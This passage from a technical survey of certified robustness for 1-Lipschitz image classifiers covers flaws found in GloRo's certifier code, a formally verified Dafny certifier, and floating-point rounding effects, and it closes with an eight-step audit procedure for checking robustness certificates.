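For the other 1-Lipschitz networks, the attack distance was between 1.7 and 3.8 times the certified radius. With unitary gradients and unrestricted pixel values, the two differed by about 4%. The true ratios of certified radius to adversarial distance may be higher than measured, because the attacks could have missed closer adversarial examples. Restricting pixel values limits the perturbations an attack can use, but the certificate still covers those that push pixels outside the valid range. This probably explains much of the drop in the ratio from 0.96 to 0.70, although the two columns also differ in the training inputs and the attack.

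The unitary-gradient networks had tighter certificates but lower accuracy. On normalised images, the best one reached 72.7%, against 79.0% for the BCOP network. On the original pixel values, the figures were 70.6% and 72.2%. Enlarging the images from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels raised the unitary-gradient network's accuracy to 78.5%, and this version certified more images than its competitors at every radius tested, up to 0.5.

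However, those radii apply to the enlarged images. If the enlargement copies each pixel into an 8-by-8 block, it multiplies Euclidean distances by 8, so a radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image corresponds to only 0.0625 on the original. The competitors first reduced the enlarged images to 32 by 32, so their radii apply unchanged to the original images. The ranking could be different if all radii were measured on the original images.

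Signed distances are also useful when there are examples of only one class. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to separate normal data from artificial samples that fill the rest of the input space, with a gap between the two. Ideally, the network's score is the signed distance to the edge of the normal data, so it also gives the size of the smallest change that could make an anomaly look normal.

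## Checking the certifier before relying on it

The formula for the certified radius is proved for exact real arithmetic, but the program that computes the certificates rounds its results, stops iterative calculations early and may contain bugs. Any of these can produce a Lipschitz bound below the true constant, which makes the certified radii too large. Clean accuracy does not reveal such faults, because they can leave every prediction unchanged.

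### Flaws in the GloRo reference code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three faults in the published code for GloRo, the training method with an "abstain" class. These faults made the code certify unstable predictions.

One bug was in the power iteration that estimates each layer's spectral norm. Each round rescales a vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length, but the code first added 10⁻⁹ to that length to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with very small weights, the vector can be shorter than 10⁻⁹. A vector of length 10⁻¹⁰ then gets length 0.09 instead of 1, and the estimated norm is too low.

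Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.45% and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This barely changed the true Lipschitz constant, but GloRo's estimate became far too small, and the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 1,318 of the 10,000 test predictions (13%) could have been stable within it.

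The reported figure was suspicious because only about three correctly classified images lacked a certificate, even though nobody had trained the network for robustness and the radius of 1.58 is close to half the smallest distance between images of different digits.

The code also mishandled ties. To calculate the abstain score, it should have left out only the predicted class, but it left out every class tied for the highest score. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained and the code certified the prediction at every radius, even though the input lay on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that such inputs exist for networks trained on three image datasets. Exact ties should be rare in 32-bit arithmetic but more common in 16-bit formats, which can represent far fewer distinct numbers.

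The remaining fault came from rounding. For networks with extremely small weights, the code could calculate a Lipschitz constant of 0, which makes every radius infinite. Tobler and colleagues reported the two programming errors to GloRo's developers. They consider the code good enough for training but recommend a verified program for the final certificates.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

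Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether code meets its specification for every possible input. The program first computes a Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of class scores, then uses these bounds to check individual predictions. They proved that whenever the program certifies a prediction, no input within the certified radius of the original is assigned a different class, provided the network computes in exact arithmetic.

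The proof covers the calculation of the bounds as well as the final comparison:

- Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, replaces power iteration. The program cuts intermediate results to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error.
- Square roots come from Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate r of √x by the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x, so stopping early gives a result that is too high. For x = 2, starting from 2, the estimates are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, while the true root is about 1.414214.
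- All arithmetic uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

The proof takes some standard mathematical facts as given, including that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

The table shows the results on a 2021 laptop. Fashion MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Data set | Hidden neurons | Radius | Certified accuracy | Shortfall from GloRo's figure | Time to compute the bounds |
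|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 95.40% | 0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points | 19 hours |

Once the bounds are available, checking a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The verified bounds lower certified accuracy only slightly. The low CIFAR-10 result has more to do with the type of network, since the program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 57.7%. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at the same radius is 81.7%, but no verified program has checked it.

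The 19 hours are probably avoidable. The first layer's matrix has 512 rows and 3,072 columns, and the program multiplies it by its transpose in the order that gives a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix. Multiplying in the other order gives a 512-by-512 matrix with the same largest eigenvalue, so each later round would need about 200 times less arithmetic.

### Rounding inside the network

The verified program assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) points out that a network running in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

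Rounding errors seem to be harmless in practice for normally trained 32-bit networks. Murray found false certificates from the verified program, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. But when Murray deliberately altered networks' weights to enlarge the rounding errors, up to 7.9% of the certified test images had false certificates, even though the networks' accuracy and Lipschitz bounds hardly changed. Rounding therefore matters most when a network comes from an untrusted source.

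Murray's solution is to demand a larger margin. Let K be a Lipschitz bound for the difference between two scores and ε the required radius. The argument has three steps:

1. At the original image, the computed margin differs from the exact one by at most E₁.
2. Within the radius, the exact margin falls by at most K · ε.
3. At the altered image, the computed margin differs from the exact one by at most E₂.

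The program therefore certifies a prediction only if the computed margin over every rival class exceeds K · ε + E₁ + E₂. If K · ε is 0.200 and the margin is 0.201, the program certifies the prediction when the allowances E₁ and E₂ are 0.0001 each, but not when they are 0.001 each.

The size of the allowances depends on the number format. Rounding changes a normal-sized number by at most a fraction u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in the standard 32-bit format and 2⁻¹¹ in the standard 16-bit format. In a sum of n products, the error can grow to (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 3,072 products, that is 0.02% in 32-bit arithmetic but 348% in 16-bit arithmetic, which is too large an allowance to be useful.

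For 32-bit networks, Murray reports a small loss of certified accuracy on every data set except CIFAR-10, where measurements from a 64-bit run recover most of the loss. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code. Murray developed both with generative AI, so the code deserves its own tests.

Rounding can also make a computed Lipschitz bound too low. On a random network with two inputs, Zhou and colleagues found that three programs based on sound theory gave a local constant of 0.041, while the true value was 0.323. Certified radii based on the lower number would be almost eight times too large. But the region had a radius of only 10⁻⁷ and lay where two neurons switch on or off. On a small MNIST network, the same programs underestimated the constant by less than 0.00001%.

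### Drift, padding and input scale

A certificate for a 1-Lipschitz network usually sets L = 1 without measuring it, so it can overstate the radii if the weight matrices have drifted from orthogonality during training.

Padding can invalidate the bound for a convolution even when the kernel is correct. With circular padding, the kernel (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) preserves the Euclidean norm of every signal with three entries, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the program pads with zeros instead, the norm of the signal (1, −√2, 1) grows by a factor of 1.28. The product bound for ten such layers would be about 11. AOL avoids this problem because its bound holds with both circular and zero padding.

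LipNeXt's shifts would remain 1-Lipschitz with zero padding, since the zeros only replace values that leave the image. Repeating the edge values would break the bound. For example, shifting (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁, x₁, x₂) copies any change in x₁, stretching it by √2.

Errors in the input scale, such as an overlooked normalisation step, lie outside the network. Checking the weights cannot reveal them, so an auditor has to test the whole path from the image file to the scores.

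### What the LipNeXt paper establishes

LipNeXt's training updates orthogonal matrices with a truncated exponential, which makes them drift slightly from orthogonality, and projects them back once per epoch. The algorithm printed in Hu and colleagues' paper normally returns the weights saved at the last projection, so truncation should leave almost no error in the finished network.

The paper reports no measured spectral norm for the final weights. In its experiment without the projection, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%, but this drop does not measure the drift. If the program still used L = 1, some of the certificates may have been invalid.

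The number format is a greater concern. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4% and leave an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the spectral norm of a rounded 4,096-by-4,096 matrix should be about 1.002. The product bound would then grow to about 1.23 over the 96 matrix multiplications in a 32-block network.

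The true constant could still be below 1.23, because the layers may not stretch the same directions. The paper also doesn't state which number format the networks used during certification. If they used bfloat16, rounding in the scores would be another source of error, since neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 10 are 0.0625 apart and a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2.

A checker should therefore start from the weights exactly as the network uses them, after any rounding, and bound their norms in 64-bit arithmetic. Gram iteration needs more steps than usual here, because all the singular values of a nearly orthogonal matrix are about equal. Ten steps would inflate the product bound for 96 multiplications by 48%, and fifteen by 1.2%. A graphics processor could do this computation in minutes, but the verified Dafny program would need about five months at the speed of its CIFAR-10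 run.

The first and last layers need separate bounds because Hu and colleagues' optimiser works only on square matrices. The first layer turns three colour values into thousands of channels, and the last turns those channels into class scores, so neither layer's matrix is square. Hu and colleagues refer readers to their code for implementation details.

Rounding errors that occur while the network runs are harder to account for. Murray's theory covers absolute values, and therefore LipNeXt's activation, but not its pooling step. Even without pooling, a rough estimate of the worst-case error for one layer of width 4,096 on an ImageNet image is 2.5 in 32-bit arithmetic, which already exceeds the margin of 1.41 needed for a radius of 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so an auditor could certify a 64-bit run much more easily, but the certificate would not apply to a faster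 bfloat16 version.

### An audit in eight steps

The first steps establish which system the auditor is testing, and the attack comes last because it takes the most computation.

1. **Reproduce the clean accuracy** with the weights, image processing and number format that the deployed system will use. A different result suggests that the published certificates belong to another version.
2. **Test the input scale.** Change one value in each colour channel from black to white and measure the distance at the network's input. Any distance above 1 means that the reported radii are too large in pixel units.
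3. **Test the norm calculation.** Run it on diagonal matrices with known entries, including very small ones. Then halve one layer's weights and double the next layer's. If the reported product bound changes, the calculation has a fault like GloRo's.
4. **Recompute every layer's bound from above**, using the rounded weights. A product above the reported L points to an underestimated norm or to drift. If the new bound is valid, the auditor can use it to recalculate the radii.
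5. **Search for inputs that a layer stretches too much**, using the layer's actual code with its padding and activation. A stretch clearly above the claimed constant reveals the wrong padding or a missing factor.
6. **Test the final formula with made-up scores.** With L = 1 for the whole list of scores, 0.70 and 0.30 should give a radius of 0.283, and a tie should give 0. A positive radius for a tie reveals GloRo's second fault.
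7. **Compare the margins with those from a 64-bit run.** Differences as large as the amount by which predictions pass the check show that rounding matters. Small differences on test images are reassuring, but a guarantee needs allowances that cover every input within the radius.
8. **Attack certified images just inside their radii**, including the images with the largest radii. A single confirmed adversarial example disproves the certificate. A certified accuracy almost equal to clean accuracy at a large radius is a reason to attack more images.

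Steps 5 and 8 can find errors but cannot prove that none exist. Even a rigorous recalculation depends on the checking program being correct and the hardware rounding as the theory assumes. If engineers later compress the weights, change the number format or replace the code that resizes images, the old result no longer applies. The audit also does not check whether the certified class is correct, which requires labelled test images.
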